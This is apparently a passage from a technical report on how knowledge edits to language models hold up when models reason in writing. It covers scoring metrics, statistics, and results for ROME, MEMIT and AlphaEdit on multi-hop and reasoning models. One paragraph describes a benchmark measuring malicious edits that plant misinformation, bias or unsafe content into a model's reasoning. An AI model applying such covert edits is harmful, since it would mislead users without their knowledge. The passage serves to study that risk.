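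The judge for Full Knowledge Entailment scores a trace by its conclusion. In one of the worked examples in the judge's prompt, the trace first names Rishi Sunak as British prime minister and then corrects this to Keir Starmer, and the example counts as entailing the new fact. A trace that corrects itself therefore gets the same score as one that gives the new fact throughout.

Hop-wise accuracy shows where a reasoning chain failed. Li and colleagues appear to ask about each hop in a separate prompt, which tests whether the model has the facts. Checking the hops within a single trace would instead show whether the model used those facts in its reasoning. Huang and colleagues use a narrower score for multi-hop questions, Intermediate Entity Used, which records only whether the edited entity served as a step in the reasoning.

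A simple program can compute the Format Rate without a judge. It doesn't measure whether the content is right, but a low value means the other scores may be unreliable. After a LoRA edit, Vision-R1 had a Format Rate of 0% but scored 73.4% for Grounded Success on one set of questions, apparently because the judge accepted reasoning outside the tags. A tester should decide beforehand whether to allow this.

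The Self-Refutation Rate comes closest to counting premise rejections, but it misses some. Its judge does not flag a trace that mentions the new fact only to explain why it is wrong, because the model never asserted that fact. The rate also includes only edits where the model gave the new fact when asked directly, so the rates for two editors can cover different sets of edits.

### Sorting the outputs

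A pass rate does not show how the failures happened. For that, the tester can give each output the first of these labels that fits:

1. **No usable answer:** the trace hit the token limit, the text is garbled, or the model never settles on an answer.
2. **New fact kept:** the final answer is the new object or follows from it.
3. **Premise rejection:** the trace mentions the new fact and dismisses it as false.
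4. **Reversion:** the final answer is the original object or follows from it, with no such dismissal.
5. **Third answer:** the final answer fits neither fact.

Most premise rejections end in the original answer, and those should count toward the total number of reversions, but some end differently. After MEMIT changed the performer of *The Unforgettable Fire* from U2 to ABBA, Qwen-2.5-7B wrote that ABBA performed it, then wrote that this was incorrect and gave "The Final Countdown" as the correct song, without returning to U2. Other outputs are hard to classify. In another example from Li and colleagues, an edit changed the sport for "halfback" from American football to association football. The edited model chose association football, wrote that the answer should be American football, and then added that halfbacks are more commonly associated with association football. If the text ends there,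 "no usable answer" is the safest label.

Two more yes-or-no entries are useful for every output: whether the trace and the final answer agree, and whether the model asserted the original fact in the trace and later corrected it. A trace containing only "Vienna, not Paris" does not count as a correction, because the model never asserted that the Louvre was in Paris.

Take the two-hop river question again. Trace A is a shortened version of the trace from the start of this report, and the other three are variations on it:

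- **A:** "The Louvre is in Vienna. But the Louvre was a palace of the French kings, on the Seine in Paris. So the city is Paris." Final answer: the Seine.
- **B:** "The Louvre is in Paris. No, it stands in Vienna, and the Danube flows through Vienna." Final answer: the Danube.
- **C:** "The Louvre is in Paris, and the Seine flows through Paris." Final answer: the Danube.
- **D:** "The Louvre is in Vienna, and the Danube flows through Vienna." Final answer: the Seine.

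| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Grounded Success | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hop-wise accuracy within the trace | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Full Knowledge Entailment | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Holistic Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Well-formed, if the tags are complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-refutation, read strictly | No | No | No | No |
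| Outcome | Premise rejection | New fact kept | New fact kept | Reversion |
| Trace and answer agree | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Original stated, then corrected | No | Yes | No | No |

Teacher forcing would give all four traces the same score, because the scorer never uses the text the model wrote. Trace A doesn't count as self-refutation because the published prompt asks for an explicit negation such as "is not" or "incorrect", and the trace goes back to Paris without one. A lenient judge might flag it anyway, so testers who want to count cases like this should include one as an example in the judge's prompt.

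### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

Suppose a tester makes 100 edits, one at a time, and asks each edited model the direct question twice, once without reasoning and once with it. The counts below are invented:

| | Kept with reasoning | Not kept with reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept in the direct answer** | 62 | 22 | 84 |
| **Not kept in the direct answer** | 6 | 10 | 16 |
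| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The share of edits that hold falls from 84% in direct answers to 68% with reasoning. Of the 100 edits, 72 had the same result both times, 22 held only in the direct answer, and 6 held only with reasoning. The exact form of McNemar's test uses only the 28 edits whose result changed. If reasoning made no difference overall, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 6 would occur about 0.4% of the time.

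The margin of error uses the same two counts. With b = 22, c = 6 and n = 100, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(28 − 2.56) / 100 ≈ 0.050

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 10 points, so the true drop is probably between 6 and 26 points. Treating the two sets of answers as if they came from different edits would widen the margin to nearly 12 points. The tester would need about 400 edits to reduce the margin to 5 points.

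If the model samples its answers, looking only at the 84 edits that worked in the direct answer overstates the harm from reasoning. Of these, 22 (26%) failed with reasoning, but some may have failed by chance. Suppose every edit had an 80% chance of holding on any run, with or without reasoning. About 20% of the edits that held on the first run would then fail on the second. The full table avoids this problem because it also includes edits that failed in the direct answer but held with reasoning, and chance produces those changes too.

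How unusable answers are counted can also decide the result. If 6 of the 22 losses were traces that ran out of tokens, leaving those edits out would give a split of 16 to 6, and the probability would rise from 0.4% to about 5%. An unusable answer is a failure for someone who wants to know whether the edit works in use, but it is not evidence that the original fact came back. The tester should therefore report the comparison with and without unusable answers.

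### When the judge is wrong

Suppose the judge correctly recognises 95% of the answers that keep the new fact and 90% of those that don't. If it is equally accurate with and without reasoning, its mistakes make the difference look smaller. The true drop is the measured one divided by 0.95 + 0.90 − 1, so the invented 16-point drop would really be about 19 points. A judge that is less accurate on long outputs can also create a false drop. If the new fact held in 84% of cases both with and without reasoning, but the judge missed a tenth of the successes only when there was a trace, the tester would measure a false drop of about 8 points. For this reason, it is better to base the main comparison on final answers alone, judged with the same prompt in both conditions.

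Scores that combine many verdicts are more sensitive to the judge's errors. The Wikidata questions in TRACK depend on four facts on average. If the judge wrongly rejected each fact 5% of the time, independently, about 19% of the four-fact traces that should pass Full Knowledge Entailment would fail it.

Measuring the judge's error rates requires people to label a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts, with enough examples from each condition. If they agreed with the judge on 95 of 100 outputs, the true agreement rate could still be anywhere between about 89% and 98%. Two existing checks found high agreement between people and models, but neither measures how well a judge reads traces. Feng and colleagues compared their judge models with one human annotator on whether the benchmark's facts were correct and necessary. Huang and colleagues report over 95% agreement between people and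 a model that filtered and labelled their dataset.

### What a trace can't show

Even a perfect reading of the trace may not show why the model gave its answer, because the edited weights also affect the answer directly. In trace C, the answer "the Danube" cannot have followed from the written steps, which lead to the Seine. The answer in trace B could also have come from something other than its written steps, but this would be hard to notice because the two match. The original fact may also have influenced the answer even if the trace never mentions Paris.

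Changing the trace partly tests whether the final answer depends on it. The tester can replace "Vienna" with "Prague", remove the sentence about the Danube, and let the model write only the final answer. If the model now names the Vltava, the answer depends on the written city. If it still names the Danube, something else is producing the answer. The result is only suggestive, because the model may treat an altered trace differently from its own. This uncertainty doesn't affect the counts of final answers, but a label such as "premise rejection" describes only what the model wrote, and identifying the cause of the failure requires separate evidence.

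## Results from ordinary models prompted to reason

In 2023, *MQuAKE* edited GPT-J and Vicuna-7B, neither of which had been trained to reason, and asked each the same multi-hop questions with two prompts. The worked examples in one prompt gave only answers, while those in the other first gave a line or two of reasoning (Nissan created the 200SX and Nissan is in Japan, so the answer is Japan). The paper applied the edits for one question at a time.

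The editing methods were plain fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a separate network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more precise one. In this table, "all facts known" is the share of cases in which the model correctly answered a separate question about each fact in the chain. All figures are percentages.

| Model and type of edit | Editor | All facts known | Multi-hop, direct | Multi-hop, with reasoning |
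|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, false facts | None | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| | Fine-tuning | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| | MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| | ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| | MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B, false facts | None | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| | MEND | 48.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| | ROME | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| | MEMIT | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-J, real changes | None | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
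| | Fine-tuning | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| | MEND | 98.5 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| | ROME | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Reasoning raised the multi-hop score of every editor except fine-tuning, which stayed near zero. Some of the gain is unrelated to the edits, because the reasoning prompt also raised the unedited model's score in two of the three tests. Dividing each score by the unedited model's score with the same prompt corrects for this. After this correction, MEMIT's gain on Vicuna almost disappears, with 16% of the unedited model's score in direct answers and 19% with reasoning. ROME on GPT-J still improved, from 18% to 50%.

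Most of ROME's success came from short chains. With reasoning, the ROME-edited model scored 37.3% on two-hop questions, close to the unedited model's 39.5%. On three-hop questions it scored 10.0% against 31.1%, and on four-hop questions 7.7% against 52.4%. Longer chains have more intermediate steps, and *CaKE* (2025) notes that these can still go wrong. The longer chains also tended to contain more edits.

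### The score to expect if each hop works

A multi-hop score will usually be lower than a single-fact score, even if nothing is wrong with the edit. If a model answers hop i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the hops succeed independently, it should answer the whole question correctly with probability p₁ × … × pₙ. At 90% per hop, that is 81% for two hops and 66% for four. A score well below this product suggests that the model has trouble combining the facts.

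The hop-by-hop scores in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* allow this comparison for direct answers. When ROME edited the first hop in layer 5 of GPT-J, the model answered the first hop correctly in 92.5% of cases and the second in 90.8%. If the hops were independent, it would have answered 84.0% of the two-hop questions correctly, but it answered only 28.3%. When the edit was in the second hop, the hop scores were 74.9% and 79.7%, so the expected score was 59.7%, and the observed score was 3.9%. The independence assumption can't explain these gaps, because no matter how the errors overlap, the model must have answered both hops correctly in at least 83.3% of the first set of cases (92.5 + 90.8 − 100) and at least 54.6% of the second.

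The product of the accuracies on the two hops is a demanding standard, because unedited models fall short of it too. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested three models of seven or eight billion parameters without written reasoning. After fine-tuning, they recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time, and they already knew 86–91% of the second hops, so the product is at least 83%. The fine-tuned models answered about 30% of the questions that used the new fact as their first hop. The unedited models had answered only about half of the same chains with their original facts, so more than half of the shortfall existed before the edit.

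A fairer baseline for an edited model is the share of cases in which it knows all the facts, multiplied by the unedited model's multi-hop score. For GPT-J on false facts, the unedited model knew every fact, so its multi-hop score measures how well it combines facts it knows. With ROME, the expected scores are 0.846 × 40.5% ≈ 34% for direct answers and 0.846 × 39.5% ≈ 33% with reasoning. The observed scores were 7.4% and 19.9%, so reasoning removed about half of the shortfall. With MEMIT, it removed only about a fifth.

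Two-hop scores can also overstate how well a model reasons from an edited fact. When the rank-one study wrote the same edit into six layers at once, the two-hop score with the second hop edited rose to 39.8%, close to the product of 45.9%. But the edits were so strong that the model often gave the new object whatever the question, and for these questions the new object was the right answer. Shi found the same split with plain fine-tuning, which scored 81–89% when the new object was the final answer. A test that mixes first-hop and second-hop edits can therefore hide a failure to reason from the new fact.

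Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, measured the gap from an attacker's side. Their benchmark covers malicious edits that insert misinformation, bias or unsafe content, and asks whether these spread into the model's later reasoning. For multi-step misinformation they used 3,000 *MQuAKE* cases. They also scored every single-hop question in each chain, but reported the average over hops instead of the share of cases with every hop right. Raising that average to the second, third and fourth power, and weighting by the number of questions of each length, gives the expected scores below for Llama3-8B:

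| Editor | Edited facts | Average single hop | Expected multi-hop | Multi-hop before the edit | Multi-hop after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 59.4 | 24 | 15.6 | 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 92.0 | 56.7 | 22 | 15.0 | 16.1 |
| IKE | 55.9 | 38.8 | 8 | 13.8 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 100.0 | 59.6 | 24 | 13.3 | 47.9 |

The unedited model already scored 13–16% on the attacker's false answers, which suggests that the scoring was lenient. ROME inserted every edited fact but raised the multi-hop score by only about 5 points, and MEMIT raised it by 1 point. IKE and WISE scored far above the product, which shouldn't happen if the model reaches its answer through separate hops and the scores measure those hops properly, so their multi-hop figures are hard to interpret.

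Edits based on real changes did better than false ones. Llama3-8B edited with ROME scored 45.6% on the real changes. Mao and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept plausible updates more readily. However, about three-quarters of the questions about real changes have only two hops, and a recent model may have learned the changes in training. The benchmark measures the gap in performance between single facts and multi-step answers, but it does not measure how a reasoning trace affects that gap, because it does not compare prompts with and without reasoning.

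### Six kinds of reasoning and three ways to fail

In *Propagation and Pitfalls*, Hua, Guo and colleagues (2024) looked beyond chains of facts. They built ReCoE, a set of 5,037 questions that need six kinds of reasoning. For superlative, comparative and sorting questions, they made false facts by swapping the facts about two entities, for example by giving one ice hockey team another's championships. For the other three kinds, they changed the numbers. Many of the facts are less tidy than the usual triples. In "Montreal Canadiens, lost in, Stanley Cup Finals", for example, the subject and relation fit several finals.

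They tested Tülu, a family of instruction-tuned Llama models, with MEMIT and with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA. An edit succeeded if the model had given the original answer beforehand and gave the new answer afterwards. These are the success rates on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Kind of reasoning | Example | QLoRA, direct → reasoning | MEMIT, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | What is the largest city in British Columbia? | 0.6 → 3.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
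| Comparative | Which of two teams has won more Stanley Cups? | 14.1 → 51.0 | 34.4 → 3.6 |
| Counting | How many symphonies did Beethoven compose? | 9.8 → 8.4 | 6.4 → 5.3 |
| Sorting | Order Nanaimo, Victoria and Seattle by size. | 11.4 → 7.6 | 3.9 → 3.5 |
| Aggregation | How many states and provinces do the US, Canada and Mexico have? | 5.8 → 5.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Subtraction | How many more provinces does Mexico have than Canada? | 7.7 → 8.6 | 7.7 → 4.3 |

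The averages for all three model sizes include results from a third method, which put the new facts in the prompt. The 33B model was too large for the team to edit with MEMIT.

| Model | Facts in the prompt, direct → reasoning | QLoRA, direct → reasoning | MEMIT, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 24.7 → 31.3 | 8.2 → 14.0 | 8.7 → 2.8 |
| 13B | 27.8 → 44.7 | 8.6 → 11.5 | 9.8 → 5.5 |
| 33B | 39.1 → 54.8 | 6.7 → 12.5 | – |

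Reasoning seems to help QLoRA and hurt MEMIT, but the two prompts were scored on different sets of questions. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if each prompt was scored on the questions the unedited model had answered correctly with it. For comparative questions on the 7B model, that means 128 questions for the direct prompt and 676 for the reasoning prompt. MEMIT's decline is still convincing, because it succeeded on 44 of the 128 and only 24 of the 676.

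QLoRA's gain on the 7B model is weaker evidence. It comes entirely from the comparative questions, and without them the average falls from 7.1% to 6.6%. Some comparative questions have only two possible answers, so a model guessing between them could reach the new answer about half the time. The gain on the 33B model is more believable, since the average without comparative questions rises from 5.5% to 10.0%.

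To find out where the reasoning failed, Hua and colleagues split success into two factors:

P′(new answer | question) = P′(new facts | question) × P′(new answer | question, new facts)

Here P′ is a probability under the edited model. The first factor measures whether the model recalls the new facts, and the second measures whether it draws the right conclusion from them. The model can recall the facts only if the edit took hold, so the team measured all three.

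They first checked whether the edit had taken hold, using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. An edit passed if the new facts had lower perplexity than the original ones afterwards. If the new facts had already been lower before the edit, the gap had to widen. They then had Claude, Anthropic's language model, compare the statements in each trace with the new facts, to see whether they were on the same subject and whether they agreed. The last measure, coherence, was whether the trace supported the model's final answer. The first and last gave these percentages on the 7B model:

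| Kind of reasoning | Edit took hold, QLoRA | Edit took hold, MEMIT | Coherent, unedited | Coherent, QLoRA | Coherent, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | 97.6 | 55.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 8.9 |
| Comparative | 97.7 | 52.3 | 73.8 | 52.5 | 0.7 |
| Counting | 99.0 | 32.4 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 24.0 |
| Sorting | 94.5 | 64.6 | 90.5 | 85.4 | 43.1 |
| Aggregation | 100.0 | 32.7 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 3.6 |
| Subtraction | 100.0 | 51.9 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 10.0 |
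| Average | 98.1 | 48.2 | 87.4 | 81.4 | 15.1 |

QLoRA's main problem was recall. The edits were in place, and the traces mostly made sense and stayed on the right subjects, but the facts in them often contradicted the edits. Dividing the 14.0% success rate by the 81.4% coherence rate suggests that the model recalled the facts it needed only about 17% of the time. This estimate is rough because the team did not measure coherence separately for traces with the right facts.

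MEMIT did worse on all three measures, most strikingly on coherence, which collapsed. In one example, the edit moved Pidgeon Island from Antarctica to Asia, and the question was whether the island is on the same continent as China. The edited model wrote that Asia is the same continent as China and that Asia includes Australia. It then answered "yes", which is right given the edit, but its reasoning never mentioned the island.

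MEMIT's losses on ReCoE therefore come mostly from damage to the model, not from reversion. On the 7B model, the average perplexity of the original facts rose from about 15 to 148, so the model got worse at predicting the old facts too. The rise was smallest for aggregation and subtraction, which have the fewest facts to edit, so the number of edits probably caused some of the damage. But coherence was also very low for those two kinds, so the number of edits can't be the whole explanation. Hua and colleagues also blame the untidy facts, which fit poorly into MEMIT's triples.

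### The same edited model with and without reasoning

Two later studies ran the same edited models with both prompts and got opposite results. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon-7b on *MQuAKE* questions, applying one question's edits at a time. Reasoning raised MEMIT's score from 5.9% to 12.6%. The paper's own editor, which uses MEMIT to add further edits for facts that follow from the first one, rose from 11.1% to 18.4%. The unedited model also improved, from 38.1% to 43.3%, but the edited models gained proportionally more. MEMIT's score rose from 15% of the unedited model's score to 29%.

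Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited many facts together in Llama 3.1-70B, a much larger model that is not trained to reason, and tested it on ReCoE:

| Editor | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 43.2 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | 26.1 | 11.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 29.7 | 31.0 |

With the reasoning prompt, AlphaEdit lost nearly half of its score and MEMIT lost more than half, while fine-tuning's score hardly changed. Even a method that Gao and colleagues designed for reasoning fell from 84.8% to 78.3% on the false facts in *MQuAKE*. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't distinguish reversions from the kind of damage that MEMIT did to Tülu.

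### When a reasoning prompt helped and when it hurt

Reasoning helped MEMIT on GPT-J, Vicuna and Falcon, where the testers applied only the edits for one question and asked about simple chains. It hurt MEMIT on Tülu and Llama, where they apparently applied many edits together and asked questions that involve comparing, counting or sorting. Because the number of edits and the type of question changed together, these studies can't show which mattered more. *MQuAKE* provides separate evidence that the number of edits matters. With reasoning, MEMIT's score on GPT-J fell from 11.8% to 5.4% when the team applied the edits for all 3,000 cases at once.

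The effect of reasoning also depends on how well the edited model answers without it. GPT-J edited with ROME or MEMIT answered only about 7% of multi-hop questions correctly without reasoning, so a trace that brought back the original fact would usually have replaced one wrong answer with another. Reasoning could barely lower that score but could raise it a lot, especially on two-hop questions. Llama edited with AlphaEdit started at 43%, so its score had much further to fall. An improvement on a very low multi-hop score therefore does not show that reasoning would be harmless for an edit that already works in direct answers.

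The gains on *MQuAKE* also came from very short traces. The worked examples taught the model to state each fact once and move on, which gives it little opportunity to question an edit.

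## Results from models trained to reason

Reasoning models write much longer traces, which give them more chances to cast doubt on an edit. Ren and colleagues ran the main text-only test on such a model, extending a benchmark by He and colleagues. Both groups edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger R1.

### One reasoning model and 200 facts

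Ren and colleagues took the first 100 facts from ZsRE, a standard set of question-answering edits, and the first 100 from WikiData-counterfact, a set of false facts about popular entities. In the single-edit test, they made one edit at a time and averaged the results. In the sequential test, they made all 100 edits to the same model and then asked about all of them. The model wrote freely, up to 1,024 tokens, and a judge model compared each answer with the expected one. People who checked 250 of the judge's verdicts agreed with 96% of them.

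These are the percentages on ZsRE for editors that change the weights or add to them. FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to one layer, and AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Editor | Edits | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| AlphaEdit | Single | 43 | 24 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| | Sequential | 46 | 35 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| ROME | Single | 36 | 42 | 3.0 | 18.0 |
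| | Sequential | 1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RECT | Single | 37 | 35 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| | Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | Single | 36 | 42 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| | Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | Single | 31 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| | Sequential | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| AdaLoRA | Single | 18 | 15 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| | Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | Single | 8 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| | Sequential | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
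| FT-L | Single | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| | Sequential | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Even with a single edit, no editor made the model give the new answer to the edited question in more than 43% of cases. The questions and the judge can't be the main reason for these low scores, because the same model did far better with the new fact in its prompt. Its reliability was 94% with IKE in tests by He and colleagues, and 85% with SCR, a baseline that retrieves stored facts, in tests by Ren and colleagues.

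The judge scored locality by comparing answers to the unrelated questions with the dataset's reference answers, and even the unedited model answered only 15.5% of the questions correctly. AlphaEdit's 13.5% after a single edit is therefore close to the starting point, while ROME's 3% is a large loss.

On WikiData-counterfact, the best single-edit reliability scores were lower still, at 32% for MEND, 31% for AlphaEdit and 30% for ROME. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to only 5% of paraphrased questions. Some of the other figures on this dataset look like copying errors. MEND and AdaLoRA have the same locality score (19.88%) and the same portability score (13.35%), and WISE's single-edit scores on those two measures are the same as on ZsRE.

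### Are reasoning models harder to edit?

Ren and colleagues conclude that editing methods that change a model's weights work less well on reasoning models than on ordinary ones. They give the example of AlphaEdit, which after sequential editing averaged 35.48 across the four scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 24.16 on the reasoning model.

The reasoning model's average comes from 100 edits, while the ordinary model's comes from the full dataset, which must contain about 1,300 facts because the model's scores move in steps of roughly 0.08 points. The extra edits lowered the ordinary model's average, so the comparison understates the gap. In separate runs on the ordinary model, AlphaEdit averaged about 43 after 50 edits and 45 after 200.

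Single edits give a fairer comparison, because damage from earlier edits can't affect them. The two models are also closely related, since DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's percentage first and the reasoning model's second:

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 / 43 | 51 / 24 | 13 / 13.5 | 10 / 8.9 |
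| ROME | 80 / 36 | 71 / 42 | 7 / 3.0 | 9 / 18.0 |
| MEND | 18 / 36 | 26 / 42 | 9 / 10.5 | 12 / 15.5 |
| WISE | 3 / 8 | 1 / 5 | 13 / 3.0 | 3 / 2.6 |

Reliability for AlphaEdit and ROME was about half as high on the reasoning model. With 100 facts per model, a 40-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance can't explain it. But MEND's reliability was twice as high on the reasoning model. MEND requires training a separate network for each model, so its scores may mostly reflect how well that training went.

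ROME's portability also went the other way, from 9% on the ordinary model to 18% on the reasoning model. This fits the results in *MQuAKE*, where a reasoning prompt helped ROME most on questions that build on the edited fact. Even if fewer edits succeed on a model, it may still apply the successful ones better. But the difference is barely larger than chance would produce. It also did not recur on a third dataset, ELKEN, where each edit is an event such as the founding of a company. There, ROME raised portability from 7.1% to 17.4% on the ordinary model, but only from 9.0% to 12.9% on the reasoning model. AlphaEdit reached about 14% on both.

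The drop in reliability may not come entirely from reasoning. Ren and colleagues stopped the ordinary model after 50 tokens, which gave it little room to spoil a correct answer. Yang and colleagues had already found that edited models without reasoning training lose many correct answers when they are allowed to keep writing. The reasoning model's limit of 1,024 tokens could also have cut off long traces before they reached an answer. Ren and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The high score with SCR doesn't rule it out, because SCR's prompt asks for an answer without explanation, which may have shortened the traces.

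AlphaEdit's results also depend on a coefficient that penalises large weight changes. On the ordinary Llama-3.1 model, raising it from 1 to 10 lowered single-edit reliability on ZsRE from 87% to 65%. With the same two settings, AlphaEdit scored 40% and 51% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 24% and 48% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Neither model was specially trained to reason, yet their scores are similar to the reasoning model's 43%. The choice of base model can therefore matter as much as whether it was trained to reason.

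Ren and colleagues claim more than their results support. The results show only that, on one pair of related models, ROME and AlphaEdit edits held about half as often when the model wrote a trace and had more room to write. They did not run the most direct test, which would be to edit the reasoning model and ask it each question twice, with the trace and without it.

They also edited a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without thinking. With single edits on ZsRE, ROME scored 68% on reliability and 5.5% on portability. They included this model only to compare sizes and do not say whether thinking was on or which token limit applied, so the 68% can't be used as evidence about reasoning. If the limit was 50 tokens, the model would rarely have finished its trace even with thinking on.

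### Four traces that lost the edit

Ren and colleagues published four full traces from the reasoning model but did not name the editor used for each. All four edits failed, but only one trace returned to the original fact.

The first edit made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, who in Greek myth is a son of Oedipus. The trace opens with "Dagobert?" and then "Wait, no". Eteocles then appears as a king of the Franks whose father was probably Clovis I, an earlier Frankish king. After another check, the trace reaches "Clovis I, not Dagobert", on the grounds that Dagobert lived later. The final answer, Clovis I, matches neither the new fact nor the original one. The edit seems to have placed Eteocles in Frankish history, where the model's other knowledge then made a different king the more likely answer.

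The second edit made the Persian king Darius III the spouse of Atreus, another figure from Greek myth. The trace first treats this as true and adds invented support, making Atreus a ruler of the Persian empire. Then the model writes that it thought Atreus was a Greek name. It claims to have checked historical records, which it had no means of doing, and to have found no Persian king called Atreus. It concludes that the question confuses Greek and Persian figures and names no spouse. This is a clear premise rejection, and the original answer never appears. The model was right that the claim makes no sense, so a more plausible edit might have survived the same check.

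The original fact did return with the third edit, which changed the constellation of the star Tau Herculis from Hercules to "Hornax". The model began its trace with "Hornax", but took it first as a Latin name for Hercules and then as the name of the star. With Hornax as the star, it could still give Hercules as the constellation in its final answer, and it never dismissed the new fact as false. The wording of the question also favored the old answer, since "Herculis" is Latin for "of Hercules".

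In the fourth case, the model lost track of the question. The edit named William Walker Scranton as Kanye West's child. In its trace, the model starts with "William Walker", concludes that this must be a character West played in the film *The Pursuit of Happyness*, and then discusses West's real name. The final answer doesn't mention a child. The prompt was an unfinished sentence, "The name of the child of Kanye West is", so the model had to infer what the user wanted. Editors often use prompts like this, but they are a poor test of a model designed to answer questions.

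In the Eteocles and Atreus traces, the model explicitly dismissed the new fact, so both count as premise rejections even though neither ended in the original answer. The Tau Herculis trace is a reversion, and the Kanye West trace ended in an unrelated answer without rejecting the edit. Ren and colleagues chose these four traces as illustrations, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. The main scores don't show this either, because the judge recorded only whether the answer matched the new fact. The published results also omit how often the unedited model knew the original facts. The 57% of single AlphaEdit edits that failed on ZsRE could include many reversions or very few.

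All four traces begin with the new object or part of it. Editors such as ROME and AlphaEdit target the words straight after the question, which is where an ordinary model puts its answer. In a reasoning model, the trace starts there, and the answer may come hundreds of tokens later. Each edit worked as optimised, but the model then treated the new object as a first guess to examine. All four traces also contain the word "Wait", though it doesn't always mark the point of failure. In the Tau Herculis trace, the model had already settled on Hercules before writing it.

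### Damage to the model's reasoning

An edit can also fail because the editor has damaged the model. To test this, Ren and colleagues gave the edited reasoning model five sets of competition and school mathematics problems. The table shows the average accuracy:

| Editor | Before editing | After 10 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 53.5 | 53.9 | 53.1 |
| ROME | 53.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
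| RECT | 53.5 | 45.1 | 0.03 |
| MEND | 53.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 100 edits with ROME, the model solved none of the problems. With AlphaEdit, it did about as well as before editing. RECT's average score after 10 edits is probably too low, because its result on one set of problems (33.02%) is a copy of its result on another. If the model had kept its original accuracy on that set, the average would have been about 52%.

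Tests of science and general knowledge showed the same pattern. The average score on three such tests was 54.2% before editing. After 100 edits, it was 52.9% with AlphaEdit and 0% with ROME, RECT and MEND.

These results affect how to interpret the sequential scores on the edited facts. After 100 ROME edits, the model gave the new answer 1% of the time, but it could no longer do anything else either, so the low score doesn't show whether the original facts came back. AlphaEdit's failures are more informative because the model could still reason through mathematics problems. It gave the new answer to only 46% of the edited questions, and general damage can't explain the other 54%.

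The collapse also occurs in the ordinary Llama-3.1 model, where ROME's reliability fell from 80% after one edit to 73% after 10, 43% after 20 and 2% after 50. MEMIT still scored 71% on this model after 500 edits but had dropped to zero by 1,000. Ren and colleagues did not report MEMIT results for the reasoning model.

Ren and colleagues explain the damage with the geometry of the model's internal states. They run n inputs through the model, record the internal state at one layer for each, and split the variation among these states into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on. The singular value σₖ measures how much the states vary along direction uₖ, and their typical size in that direction is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the internal state by Δh, the shift relative to this typical size is

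Rₖ = √n × |uₖᵀΔh| / σₖ

When Rₖ is above 1, the edit has moved the state further along direction k than ordinary inputs usually do. Some directions have a very small σₖ, so even a slight shift along them is large in relative terms. Shifts from successive edits add up if they are in the same direction.

This measure alone doesn't explain which editors do harm. After one edit to the reasoning model, ROME and AlphaEdit both raised Rₖ above 1 for 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at almost every layer measured, but only one of them later destroyed the model.

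A second measurement separates them better. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions at layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means a close match and 0 means none. For the reasoning model, the results were:

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | After 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| ROME | 0.936 | 0.125 | 0.000 |

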